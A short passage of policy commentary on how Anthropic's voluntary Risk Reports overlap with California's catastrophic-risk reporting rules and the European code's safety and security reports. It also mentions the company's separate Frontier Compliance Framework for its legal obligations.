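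Some of what Anthropic now does voluntarily overlaps with its legal duties. Its Risk Reports contain broadly the same information that California requires in quarterly reports on catastrophic risk and that the European code expects in safety and security reports. The company keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, so weakening its voluntary policy would not remove them. However, those obligations mostly concern what a company must plan and disclose.
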